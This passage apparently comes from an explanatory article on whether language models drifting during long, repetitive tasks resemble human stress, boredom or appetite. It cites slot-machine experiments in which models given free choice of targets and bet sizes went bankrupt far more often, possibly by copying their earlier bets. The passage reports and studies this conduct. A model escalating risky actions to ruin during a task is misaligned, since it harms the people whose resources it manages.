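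Comparisons between drifting language models and human appetites are more doubtful. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that long, repetitive tasks may affect a model somewhat as stress or boredom affects a person, but they warn against taking such words literally. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. A model could keep raising its bets, as a gambler might, just by copying the pattern of its earlier bets, without wanting anything more.
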